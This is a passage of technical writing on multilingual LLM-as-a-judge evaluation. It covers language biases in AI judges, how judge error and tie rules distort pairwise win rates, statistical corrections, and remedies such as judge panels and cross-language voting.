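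The amount of training text doesn't fully explain this order, since judges did better in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, which have more text online. Zhou and colleagues suggest that similarity to English also matters. That is plausible, but 15 languages are too few to separate similarity to English from other traits European languages share, such as an alphabet.

The gap between English and other languages was smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in psychology, business and economics. A technical test such as m-ArenaHard may therefore be less affected by this problem than a test of everyday or cultural questions.

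An exam also tests what the judge knows, so a judge that picks the wrong answer in Yoruba may have understood both options but failed to recall the fact. The options are short, so the results don't show how well a judge notices clumsy grammar or an unnatural tone in a long answer. Accuracy on free-form writing could be higher or lower than these results suggest.

Zhou and colleagues also translated only the question or only the answers, and report that the language of the answers usually had more effect on accuracy. But the paper swaps the formulas for the two effects. The "question effect" subtracts the accuracy with translated answers, and the "answer effect" subtracts the accuracy with a translated question. If the calculations followed these formulas, the conclusion would be reversed. The language of the answers also mattered more in the same comparison with answers in two different languages,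 which doesn't have this problem.

### When the two answers are in different languages

For the second test, one answer was in English and the other in one of the 14 other languages. The correct answer was in English in half the pairs. A judge that ignores language should be equally accurate in both halves, so Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as the difference:

preference = accuracy when the English answer is correct − accuracy when the other answer is correct

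Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the correct answer is in English and 70% of the time when it is in Hindi, a 20-point preference for English. It chooses the English answer in 90% of pairs where English is correct and 30% of pairs where Hindi is correct. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, it chooses English 60% of the time overall, when it should do so 50% of the time. In general, the judge's rate of choosing English is 50% plus half the preference.

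Most judges preferred English when the question was in English. When the question was in the other language, the result depended on the judge. Aya Expanse 32B still preferred English in nearly every language, even though Cohere built it to be multilingual. M-Prometheus nearly always preferred the language of the question, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language. Judges therefore tend to prefer English, but not all of them do. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* instead tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same pair appears in English, in Chinese or in a mix of the two.

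Zhou's judges showed these preferences despite instructions to ignore language. Those instructions were the only remedy in the experiment, and every run included them, so the results don't show whether they helped.

### Does fluency explain the preference?

A judge might choose English answers only because English is more familiar to it. Perplexity measures this familiarity, and is low when a model can easily predict a text's words. Earlier research found that judges tend to favour text with low perplexity, including their own writing.

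To test this explanation, Zhou and colleagues measured each judge's perplexity on both answers. An exam answer can have high perplexity just because its phrasing is unusual for the judge. So they asked the judge to answer the question in its own words, had GPT-4.1 fit each exam answer into that phrasing, and measured perplexity only on the words that gave the answer.

When M-Prometheus compared English answers with Chinese ones, its preference had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. The judge tended to favour the more familiar answer, but this correlation explains only about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

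They then predicted the judges' preferences from perplexity alone, and again from perplexity and language together. Adding the language improved the predictions most for languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They concluded that familiarity explains only part of the preference.

The perplexity measurements contain errors, partly because GPT-4.1's rewriting may not fully match a judge's style. The paper acknowledges that such errors would make perplexity look less important than it is and language look more important than it is.

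### Higher scores for less common languages

An experiment from July 2026 seems to show the opposite, with judges giving higher scores to less common languages. It used M-RewardBench, a set of English prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, translated into 22 other languages. The researchers took 100 rejected answers in each of four categories (chat, hard chat, reasoning and safety) and had eight evaluators score each language version separately. Four were AI judges that gave a mark from 1 to 5, with instructions in the language of the answer. The other four were reward models, which produce a single number for quality and which developers mostly use to train other models.

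Averaged over the four judges and four categories, the same answers scored 3.71 in Hindi, 3.51 in Greek and 3.50 in Persian, but 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models scored English lowest on average and Greek highest, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations.

The researchers class none of the 23 languages as low-resource. Even among the "less common" ones, they class Hindi and Persian as high-resource and Greek as mid-resource. The test didn't include Swahili or Yoruba, the languages in which Zhou's judges did worst.

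Some of the difference could come from translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that judges favour machine-translated text over human writing, even when the translation gets the meaning wrong. But translation alone can't explain the high Hindi scores, because the French and Italian answers were also translations and the judges scored them slightly below the English originals.

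#### Why comparing pairs hides the shift

If a judge adds half a point to every Hindi answer, the better answer in a Hindi pair still scores higher. The researchers checked this by counting how often the preferred answer scored at least as high as the rejected one. The table shows the results for chat prompts and the average mark for rejected answers.

| Judge | Mark, English | Mark, Hindi | Pairs in right order, English | Pairs in right order, Hindi |
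|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 4.42 | 4.64 | 81.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.40 | 4.01 | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| M-Prometheus 14B | 3.18 | 3.75 | 91.6% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.87 | 4.15 | 87.6% | 85.1% |

Qwen2.5's mark rose by 0.61 in Hindi while its accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably miss the shift. Such a shift matters a great deal if a system accepts every answer above a fixed score. When the reward models used one threshold for all languages, the share of answers accepted differed by an average of 33.4 points between the most and least favoured languages. In hard chat the difference was 43.0 points.

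Pairwise accuracy drops sharply in some languages, although the researchers describe it as uniformly high. On chat prompts, one reward model ordered 97% of English pairs correctly but only 56% of Hebrew pairs. All four judges in the table were also less accurate in Hindi than in English. These four judges' accuracies are probably too high, because equal scores count as correct, so a judge that gave every answer a 5 would get 100%.

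#### The role of uncertainty

The researchers also tested whether reward models give higher scores when a text is less predictable to them. Across the 23 languages, the correlation between average unpredictability and average score was 0.81. Within a single language, however, less predictable answers scored higher in some categories and lower in others. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and category, language still helped predict the scores after the researchers accounted for unpredictability.

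Their method exposes a weakness in Zhou's fluency test. Models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they split unfamiliar languages into more of them. Perplexity measures average unpredictability per token, so the extra tokens can make an unfamiliar language look normal. By one model's measure, the Hebrew answers were 2.6 times as unpredictable as the English ones in total, but almost equally unpredictable per token. Zhou's test used the per-token average, so some of the effect it attributed to language may have come from unfamiliarity. The July experiment used totals and still found a separate effect of language, which suggests that the main conclusion holds.

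### How both experiments can be right

Aya Expanse 32B was a judge in both experiments. When it scored answers one at a time, it gave the rejected Hindi answers an average of 4.32 across the four categories and the rejected English answers 3.84. When it had to choose between languages, it usually chose English. Scoring one answer at a time doesn't involve that choice, so an evaluator can't predict which of two languages a judge will prefer from the average scores it gives them.

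The July experiment scored only rejected answers, so it couldn't show how good ones score. *MM-EVAL* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) scored both kinds in 122 languages. Its good answers were reading-comprehension tests translated by people, and its bad answers were the same tests with the passages, questions and choices mixed up. In languages with less training text, bad answers scored higher and good answers scored lower, narrowing the gap between them.

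In extreme cases, Prometheus 2 gave one intact test 5 in English but 1 in Malayalam, with feedback that the question had nothing to do with the passage. It gave a scrambled test 1 in English but 5 in Amharic, with positive feedback on the match between passage and question.

This pattern fits both experiments. Suppose good and bad answers average 4.5 and 1.5 in English, but 3.5 and 2.5 in another language. An experiment that scores only bad answers will show the judge to be one point more generous in the second language. An experiment that compares good answers with bad ones will show the judge to be less accurate there, because a one-point gap is easier to reverse by mistake than a three-point gap.

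On mathematics problems, however, the judges that Son and colleagues tested were more accurate in low-resource languages. A language model had written the incorrect solutions, and its mistakes were probably easier to spot in languages it wrote badly. This matters for win rates because, in a real evaluation, a judge may similarly do well in a language it knows poorly if one of the two models writes much worse than the other.

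### What each bias does to a win rate

#### A constant shift mostly cancels

When both answers are in the same language, a judge that is equally generous to both still picks the same winner. The shift found in the July experiment therefore has little direct effect on a win rate if it is the same for both answers. But the shift may differ between them. For example, a judge that favours text that reads like a translation will favour whichever model writes that way.

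A shift can also push scores to the top of the scale. Aya Expanse 32B gave the rejected Hindi answers in hard chat an average of 4.74 out of 5. Scores were whole numbers, so at least 74% of those answers must have received a 5, and a better answer could only tie with them. Some evaluators pick the winner by comparing scores given to each answer separately. With this method, a judge that scores generously will turn wins into ties, and how much the tested model loses then depends on the tie rule.

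#### Random error pulls the score towards 50%

Suppose there are no ties and the judge picks the wrong winner with probability e, whichever model deserved to win. The tested model keeps most of its wins and gains some of the reference model's:

measured win rate = true win rate × (1 − e) + (1 − true win rate) × e

Rearranging gives

measured win rate − 50% = (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 50%)

A judge with a 10% error rate shrinks every lead by a fifth. A judge that guesses (e = 50%) gives every model a score of 50%. The error rates in the table are assumed. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for about an 80% chance of a significant result.

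| Error rate | Score if the true rate is 70% | Score if the true rate is 30% | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| 10% | 66% | 34% | 70 |
| 20% | 62% | 38% | 130 |
| 30% | 58% | 42% | 300 |
| 45% | 52% | 48% | 4,900 |

If the judge's error rate is 10% in English and 30% in Swahili, a model that truly wins 70% of comparisons in both languages will score 66% in English and 58% in Swahili, and its developer might conclude that its Swahili is weaker. A model that truly wins only 30% in both will seem to do better in Swahili than in English. Languages with unreliable verdicts also pull every model's average across languages towards 50%.

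Random error by the judge can hide a model's lead but can't create one. Aya Expanse won about 96.5% of the Hebrew comparisons with Qwen2.5 described earlier. If a judge errs at random at a rate of e, no model can score above 1 − e, so the judge's random error rate on those pairs was at most about 3.5%. A consistent bias in the judge could still explain the Hebrew lead.

The formula assumes that a judge is equally likely to miss a win and a loss. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a more general version:

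measured rate = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × true rate + (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the chance that the judge correctly labels a win for the tested model, and q₀ is the chance that it correctly labels a loss. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, the judge is more likely to mistake a loss for a win than a win for a loss. This pulls scores towards 75%, so a model level with the reference scores 60%.

#### Unsure judges and the tie rule

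Zhou's judges had to choose a winner, but most judges in multilingual evaluations can call a tie. The rule for scoring ties then determines how a judge's uncertainty affects the score. Suppose a model's answer is actually better in 70% of comparisons in both English and Swahili, but the judge can't tell which answer is better in 10% of the English pairs and 40% of the Swahili pairs.

| What happens when the judge can't tell | English score | Swahili score |
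|---|---|---|
| It has to guess | 68% | 62% |
| It calls a tie, λ = 1/2 | 68% | 62% |
| It calls a tie, λ = 0 | 63% | 42% |
| It calls a tie, ties excluded | 70% | 70% |

Giving ties half credit has the same average effect as guessing. As in the earlier Hindi and Urdu example, giving ties no credit makes a strong model seem to be losing in Swahili, and excluding ties recovers the true rate only if the judge is equally likely to be unsure about wins and losses.

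If some answers really are tied, random errors under λ = 0 pull the score towards (1 − T)/2 rather than 50%. Two evenly matched models with a tie rate of T would get this score.

#### Answers in the wrong language

A judge's preference between languages affects a win rate when one model replies in the wrong language. Suppose two models write equally well, but the tested model answers 10% of Hindi prompts in English. If Hindi speakers would always prefer the Hindi answer in those cases, the tested model wins only half of the other 90%, so its true win rate is 45%.

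A judge that ignores language gives the model that makes the mistake a score of 50%. A judge that picks the English answer in 65% of the mixed pairs gives that model 51.5%, which is higher than the other model's score. A judge that picks the English answer in only 10% of the mixed pairs gives it 46%, which is close to the right result.

Telling a judge to ignore language, as Zhou and colleagues did, is therefore suitable for testing the judge's bias but not for scoring a chatbot whose users expect a reply in their own language. The evaluation of Aya 23 described earlier avoided this problem by telling its judge that a good answer must be in the right language. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), the judge checks only whether the central facts are right and accepts an answer in any language, so a separate label has to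 record whether the language was right.

Judges don't always penalise stray foreign words. Son and colleagues took good answers in seven languages and had GPT-4o insert words from other languages into copies of them. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o preferred the unaltered answer only 69% of the time, compared with 98% for the best judge in the test. Cohere used that version of GPT-4o as the judge in its original comparison of Aya Expanse with Qwen2.5. If one model mixes languages more than the other, a judge like GPT-4o may not penalise it enough.

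### Correcting the scores

The July experiment tried to correct the shift in separate scores by subtracting from each score its language's average deviation from the overall average. This reduced the gap in acceptance rates from 33.4 points to 11.6. A gap remained partly because scores were more spread out in some languages than in others. The correction is useful for filters and ratings, but it doesn't change a same-language win rate, where the shift already cancels.

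Other remedies change the judge or combine several judges. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* proposes a training method that makes judges less partial to translated text. Without using human ratings, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, correct judges that are unusually harsh or generous in one language compared with other judges. Their method can't detect a bias that all the judges share, which is a serious limit because the July experiment found a similar bias in all eight evaluators.

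Correcting a win rate for judge error takes human verdicts on a sample of the pairs, as in the prediction-powered inference described earlier. Lee and colleagues use them to estimate q₁ and q₀, and then reverse their formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the Swahili model, with a measured win rate of 58% and an error rate of 30%, this gives (0.58 − 0.30)/0.40, or 70%, the true rate. Using the English error rate of 10% would give only 60%, so each language needs its own human sample.

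Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For all six models, the uncorrected win rates differed noticeably from the human ones, and the correction removed most of the difference. However, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

The intervals get wider as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this divisor is small. The divisor is 0.8 for a judge with a 10% error rate, 0.4 at 30%, and 0.1 at 45%, which makes any mistake in the measured win rate ten times as large.

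In a language the judge reads poorly, it can be better to use human verdicts directly than to use them to correct the judge's score. Suppose the true win rate is 70%, and an evaluator has AI verdicts on 500 prompts and human verdicts on 200 pairs, in half of which people preferred the tested model's answer. The corrected score then has a margin of error of about 8 points if the judge's error rate is 10%, and about 20 points if it is 30%. Human verdicts alone, on 200 randomly chosen pairs, would give a margin of about 6 points.

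Even with unlimited AI verdicts, the judge must agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs for the correction to give a narrower interval than the human verdicts alone. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena reached that level, though GPT-4.1-mini did on the easier prompts of AlpacaEval. PPI++, an improved form of prediction-powered inference, starts with the human win rate and adjusts it using the AI verdicts, giving them less weight when they are less informative.

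## Does a verdict survive translation?

If a judge gave the same verdict on a pair of answers in every language, evaluators could compare its verdicts with human ones once, in English, and then rely on it in every other language. Researchers can test whether verdicts hold across languages by translating pairs with a known better answer and checking whether the judge still picks that answer.

### The same pairs in English, Chinese and a mixture

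*Does the Judge Prefer English?* ran this test on all 419 pairs in LLMBar, an English benchmark in which one answer follows the user's instruction better than the other. The pairs are hard because 319 come from sets that LLMBar's creators built to mislead judges.

GPT-4.1 Mini translated each instruction and both answers into Chinese. It also wrote a version that mixes Chinese and English, as many people do when they discuss technical subjects. It was told to keep every mistake, since a translation that corrected the weaker answer would spoil the test. Four judges then compared each pair in all three versions and in both orders, which gives 838 verdicts per judge and version. The judges could call a tie and were told not to favour a language.

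The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer, in percent, with no credit for ties and with half credit.

| Judge | English, λ = 0 | Chinese, λ = 0 | Mixed, λ = 0 | English, λ = 1/2 | Chinese, λ = 1/2 | Mixed, λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5 | 83.3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
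| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 |

Every judge was most accurate in English under both tie rules. In Chinese, accuracy was 3.0 to 6.2 points lower when ties earned no credit and 2.7 to 6.0 points lower when they earned half credit.

The tie rule does affect how we read DeepSeek's result. DeepSeek tied more often in mixed text (4.8%) than in English (1.9%), but its share of wrong verdicts hardly changed (8.7% and 8.6%). With ties excluded, its accuracy is 90.9% in mixed text and 91.2% in English. The other three judges made more wrong choices in mixed text than in English, and all four did in Chinese.

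#### How many verdicts changed

More verdicts changed than the drop in accuracy suggests, because some changes raised accuracy. Between English and Chinese, GPT-4.1 Mini changed 14.4% of its verdicts, Claude 14.2%, and Gemini and DeepSeek 11.1% each. Between English and the mixture, the rates ranged from 10.7% to 12.9%.

For GPT-4.1 Mini, the published figures imply that about 85 of the 838 verdicts were right in English but wrong or tied in Chinese, while about 33 changed in the opposite direction. If translation only added the variation found between two runs of the same test, the two numbers would be about equal. The paper reports a significant imbalance for every judge in both versions. However, it treats the two orders of a pair as independent evidence, which overstates the sample size, so DeepSeek's result in Chinese (p = 0.0105) is less certain than its p-value suggests.

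The experiment also didn't include English paraphrases for comparison, and rewording alone might flip some verdicts. Swapping the order of the two answers in English changed 12.1% of verdicts on average, roughly as many as translating the pair did.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translations. An automatic check for missing text and altered numbers flagged 19 pairs, and without them the flip rates were still between 9.1% and 13.8%. But no bilingual person checked whether each translation kept the original mistakes. If GPT-4.1 Mini fixed a subtle error while translating, a judge that called the two answers equal would be right but still lose credit.

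#### What this does to a win rate

Suppose a model's answers are truly better than the reference's in 70% of pairs, and the judge misjudges wins and losses equally often. With GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy and half credit for ties, the model would score 61.5% in English and 59.1% in Chinese. On LLMBar's 100 ordinary pairs, where the four judges' average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 87.9%, the scores would be 67.1% and 65.2%. In both cases, translation lowers a strong model's score by about two points. This is small compared with the total effect of the judge's errors, but it could change the ranking of models with close scores.

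Swapping the order of the answers can make the difference larger. Gemini's verdict changed with the order in 10.3% of English pairs and 22.2% of mixed ones. If the evaluator recorded these conflicts as ties worth no credit, and there were no other ties, a model equal to the reference would score 44.9% in English and 38.9% in mixed text. The gap would come entirely from the judge being less consistent on mixed text.

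#### Two copies of one answer

To test whether the judges prefer English, the paper gave them the better answer in English alongside its Chinese translation. The right verdict is a tie, which was by far the most common one.

| Judge | Tie | Chose English | Chose Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97.5% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 95.6% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.6% | 3.1% | 4.3% |
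| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.3% | 2.6% | 15.0% |

When the judges chose a winner, all four picked the Chinese copy more often, but only Claude's preference is large. With half credit for ties, the Chinese copies would score about 56% against the English originals under Claude and about 51% or 52% under the others. Most of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested leaned towards English, but those were different models, and they had to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

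A judge can therefore be less accurate in Chinese without being biased against Chinese. Telling it to ignore language doesn't address the lower accuracy, and these judges already had that instruction.

### One answer at a time in 25 languages

Two languages are too few to tell how general the problem is. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges in 25 languages on question answering, mathematics, translation, dialogue and summarization. The judges saw one answer at a time, rather than a pair, and either marked it correct or incorrect or graded it from 1 to 5. Every answer was the benchmark's own reference answer, so a perfect judge would accept them all.

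Fu and Liu treated a judge's verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate rater, then used Fleiss' κ to measure how well these raters agreed. They report an average of about 0.3, but the values in their main results average 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Neither larger models nor the multilingual Aya Expanse were reliably more consistent. Agreement with the English verdicts tended to be higher for European languages than for languages with little training text.

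Even with a κ this low, a judge may rarely change its verdict between languages. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the question-answering references. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would agree 95.4% of the time by chance alone, so its κ of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% actual agreement. GPT-4o had the highest κ in the study, 0.54, on summaries, but it accepted only 65.6% of them, and its verdicts in two languages agreed only about 79% of the time.

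When nearly every verdict is the same, chance agreement is high, so κ can be low even if verdicts rarely change. With correct reference answers, every "incorrect" verdict is a mistake, so a low κ mostly means that the judge's mistakes fall on different answers in different languages. The κ of 0.3 doesn't measure how often a pairwise verdict would flip. A judge that is stricter in one language than another also gets a lower κ, though this difference in strictness has little effect when both answers in a pair are in the same language.

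Raw agreement has the opposite weakness. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess advice on matters such as finance in English and five other languages. When asked whether the answers were safe, GPT-4o-mini was 100% consistent across languages, but only because it gave every answer the same verdict, which would not help anyone find the unsafe ones.

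### The language of the instructions

An evaluator who translates an answer can keep the judge's instructions in English or translate them too. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, compared nine ways of instructing four judges in 27 languages, 18 of them African languages with little training text. The judges gave 1.07 million separate scores from 1 to 5, mostly to answers written by people.

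The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of instructions explained 1.2%. The combination of the two explained a further 5.6%, because instructions that raised one judge's scores lowered another's.

The effect of translation is clearest when the instructions are in the answer's own language. Compared with plain English instructions, these raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32 and the two Qwen judges' by 0.20 and 0.10. In Yoruba, Aya's scores dropped by 2.16 points, more than half the scale's range.

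Language may not be the cause of either change. Gemma's score was unusually low with the plain English instructions and rose with every other approach, so part of its gain did not come from translation. Native speakers had checked the translated instructions in only some of the languages, and a bad Yoruba prompt may explain Aya's change.

Human ratings of translations into African languages give a better test, because they show whether a judge's scores became more accurate. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the human ratings when the instructions were in English, named the language and told the judge not to penalise it. Writing the instructions in the language itself raised Gemma's correlation to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. An evaluator who reuses a prompt that worked well with another judge could therefore make the results worse.

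The drop in Aya's correlation matters more for pairwise comparison than the shifts in average scores, because it means the judge became worse at telling good translations from bad ones.

### How often researchers check the judge

Accuracy depends on both the judge and the language, so checking a judge only in English is not enough. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) searched the main archive of language-processing papers to see how often researchers go beyond English. Of the 650 papers it found that mention AI judges or evaluators, 33 used one in a multilingual or low-resource setting.

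Of those 33 papers, 23 compared the judge with people or with known right answers in at least one language. Two, including Fu and Liu's, checked only whether the judge was consistent with itself. The other eight reported no direct check.

Some of the 23 papers that checked their AI judge did so only in English. One built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only on an English test. Three of the eight papers without a check used AI judges on low-resource languages, where errors are most likely. One of these three compared answers in 18 languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Yoruba, and treated the AI judge's preferences as correct.

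Fifteen papers also used judges from only one model family, and ten of those used only GPT. If GPT judges poorly in some language, all ten would share that weakness. The review covers only papers whose titles or abstracts matched its search terms, so the proportions may differ in the wider literature.

### Human and AI verdicts in ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) is one of the papers that did check. It compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Marathi. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts for each language rather than translating them from English: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada prompt is about why film actors don't rise in politics in Karnataka as they do in neighbouring states.

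Three native speakers and one AI judge, GPT-4, compared 21,690 pairs of answers. Each judge could choose either answer or call them equally good or bad. They also rated 2,880 answers individually for language quality, how well they did the task, and whether they contained made-up information. The native speakers gave about 90,000 verdicts and ratings in total.

| Measure | Pairs | Single ratings |
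|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (κ) | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4 (κ) | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| The same, cultural prompts only | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| The same, health and finance prompts | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Match between human and GPT-4 rankings (Kendall's τ) | 0.76 | 0.65 |

GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other when it compared two answers. Agreement was much lower when it rated answers one at a time, especially in Bengali and Odia. It gave higher marks than people did, missed made-up information and was poor at spotting grammatical mistakes. Being generous to both answers matters less when comparing them, which probably explains some of the difference.

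The 0.49 slightly overstates how close GPT-4 comes to human agreement, because it measures agreement with the annotators' combined verdict, which contains less individual error than the single verdicts behind the 0.54. Agreement is also low on pairs in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, which the average doesn't show.

GPT-4 and the annotators agreed more on how to rank the models than on individual comparisons. A Kendall's τ of 0.76 means that they put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. The figure was about 92% in Gujarati, 83% in Bengali and 91% in Marathi, where agreement on individual comparisons was low. The wide range of models probably helped, from GPT-4o to small models with no extra training in Indian languages. Models closer in quality would be harder to order. Comparing pairs didn't give the better ranking in every language. In Telugu, τ was 0.70 for pairs and 0.91 for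 single ratings.

GPT-4 also favoured itself. It ranked its own answers 1.4 places higher, on average, than people did.

#### Where people call a tie and the judge does not

GPT-4 called fewer ties than the annotators did. The gap was widest when the annotators had found made-up information in both answers. GPT-4 still picked a winner in 87% of those pairs, compared with 53% for the annotators.

Watts and colleagues looked at examples and found that GPT-4 would pick a winner even when both answers were gibberish, and that it was misled by made-up claims stated confidently. Picking a winner between two flawed answers isn't always a mistake, since one can be less bad than the other. The study also recorded a tie when three annotators gave three different verdicts, so some of the human ties are disagreements.

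The tie rule determines how much this difference matters. If two models are evenly matched on those flawed pairs, each scores 50% with half credit for ties, whether people or GPT-4 judge them. With no credit for ties, each scores 26.5% from people and 43.5% from GPT-4, so replacing people with GPT-4 would seem to improve both models by 17 points.

### Which remedies help

#### Translating everything into English

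Judges do best in English, but translating answers into English first doesn't necessarily help them. Mehrabi and colleagues had four judges do this with the African translations that have human ratings, and all four got worse. Their correlation with human ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.33 for Gemma, from 0.40 to 0.27 for the smaller Qwen model, and by about 0.08 for the other two, compared with judging the original text under English instructions. A translation can hide the clumsy grammar or wrong word that a native speaker would notice. This probably matters most when the judge has to assess fluency, as it does here and in most comparisons of free-form writing.

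#### Asking several judges

A panel should help if its members make different mistakes. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time, independently, reach 78% by majority vote. But if one judge is right 80% of the time in a language and the other two can only guess, the majority is right 65% of the time. A panel that works well in English can therefore be less accurate than its best member in a language that the others read poorly.

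Fu and Liu tested a majority vote of Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5 and Aya Expanse. They report that the vote was usually more consistent across languages than the worst of the three models, which is a weak standard. The table also shows the best of the three, with consistency measured by κ on correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

| Task | Worst member | Best member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
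| Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Translation | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Dialogue | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Summaries | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The panel beat its best member on two of the five tasks, and on none of them when the judges gave grades. Its average κ here was 0.29, against 0.27 for Qwen2.5 alone and 0.34 for GPT-4o alone. A panel mainly protects against choosing a bad judge by accident. Fu and Liu measured only the panel's consistency, so their results don't show whether its verdicts were more often right.

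In *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), a panel of models acting as a judge did slightly worse than its strongest member. The task was to find the scientific paper behind a German claim, and the system used a judge when two search methods disagreed. A panel of three small models and Llama 3 70B scored 0.605, where 1 would mean that the right paper always came first. Llama 3 70B alone scored 0.618, and GPT-5.5 alone scored 0.653.

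A vote also can't settle which criteria the judges should apply. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, six judges assessed whether financial and similar advice was safe, and their agreement was no better than chance in any of the six languages, including English. Claude Haiku rated most answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted most of them. In this case, a majority vote would mainly reflect which judges the evaluator had picked.

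#### Voting across languages

An evaluator can also keep one judge and show it the same answer in several languages. Fu and Lu (2026) tested this in *When Languages Disagree* with Qwen2.5 7B. The model translated each item itself and judged every version, and the majority vote decided the final verdict. Each item was a question or short text with one answer, which the judge had to mark correct or incorrect. Half of the answers were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

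They compared the vote with repeated votes in the original language, a second look in the original language, and their own method, SEMJ. In SEMJ, the judge gives a verdict and a reason in each of four languages. If the verdicts differ, the judge reads them all with their reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Vote in one language | Second look in one language | SEMJ |
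|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6 | 49.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0 | 50.4 | 67.9 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Pronouns, second version | 49.0 | 50.2 | 48.1 | 49.0 | 50.4 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 74.5 | 75.3 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 62.5 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 63.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-ProX) | 56.2 | 57.1 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Voting across languages raised the judge's score by about one point on four tests but lowered it by 10 points on XCOPA and 17 on Wino-X, leaving it no better than chance on both. Fu and Lu conclude that the verdicts are too noisy to combine by a simple vote. The translations may be part of the reason. Wino-X tests whether the judge can tell what a pronoun such as "it" refers to, and in a language with grammatical gender, the translator has to guess the answer before choosing the pronoun.

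Voting repeatedly in one language changed almost nothing, because the judge mostly repeated itself.

#### Letting the judge reconsider

SEMJ was the most accurate method on all six tests. It gained 1.4 to 6.0 points over a single verdict, with an average of 3.7. Having the judge reconsider without the other languages gained about 1.4 points on average, so reconsidering alone may account for a little over a third of the improvement.

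Stronger judges also improved. On XCOPA, GPT-4.1 rose from 82.8% to 85.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 85.5% to 88.6%. On XStoryCloze, GPT-4.1 rose from 94.6% to 96.9%, cutting its errors by about two fifths. Beyond three rounds, Qwen's verdicts became more consistent across languages but less accurate.

Fu and Lu tested the method on single answers with a known right verdict, so the gains may not carry over to comparisons of two long pieces of writing. The method also takes many more calls to the judge than a single verdict. An evaluator with a weak judge would gain far more by switching to a better one. On XCOPA, a single verdict from GPT-4.1 was right 82.8% of the time, while Qwen2.5 7B reached only 63.4% even with the translation and reconsideration steps.

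## LaoBench and the choice of reference model

Every pairwise score also depends on the reference model. If the reference is too strong, all the tested models lose nearly every comparison and their scores bunch near zero. If it writes better in one language than in another, that lowers every tested model's score in the language it writes better. *LaoBench* chose a reference close in strength to the models it tested and states nearly every step of its scoring, so it is a good worked example.

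### Scoring 500 Lao prompts

The open-ended part of the benchmark has 500 prompts based on Lao textbooks, government documents and other local sources, not on translations from English. Eleven models answered them, with instructions to write only in Lao. The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-5-High.

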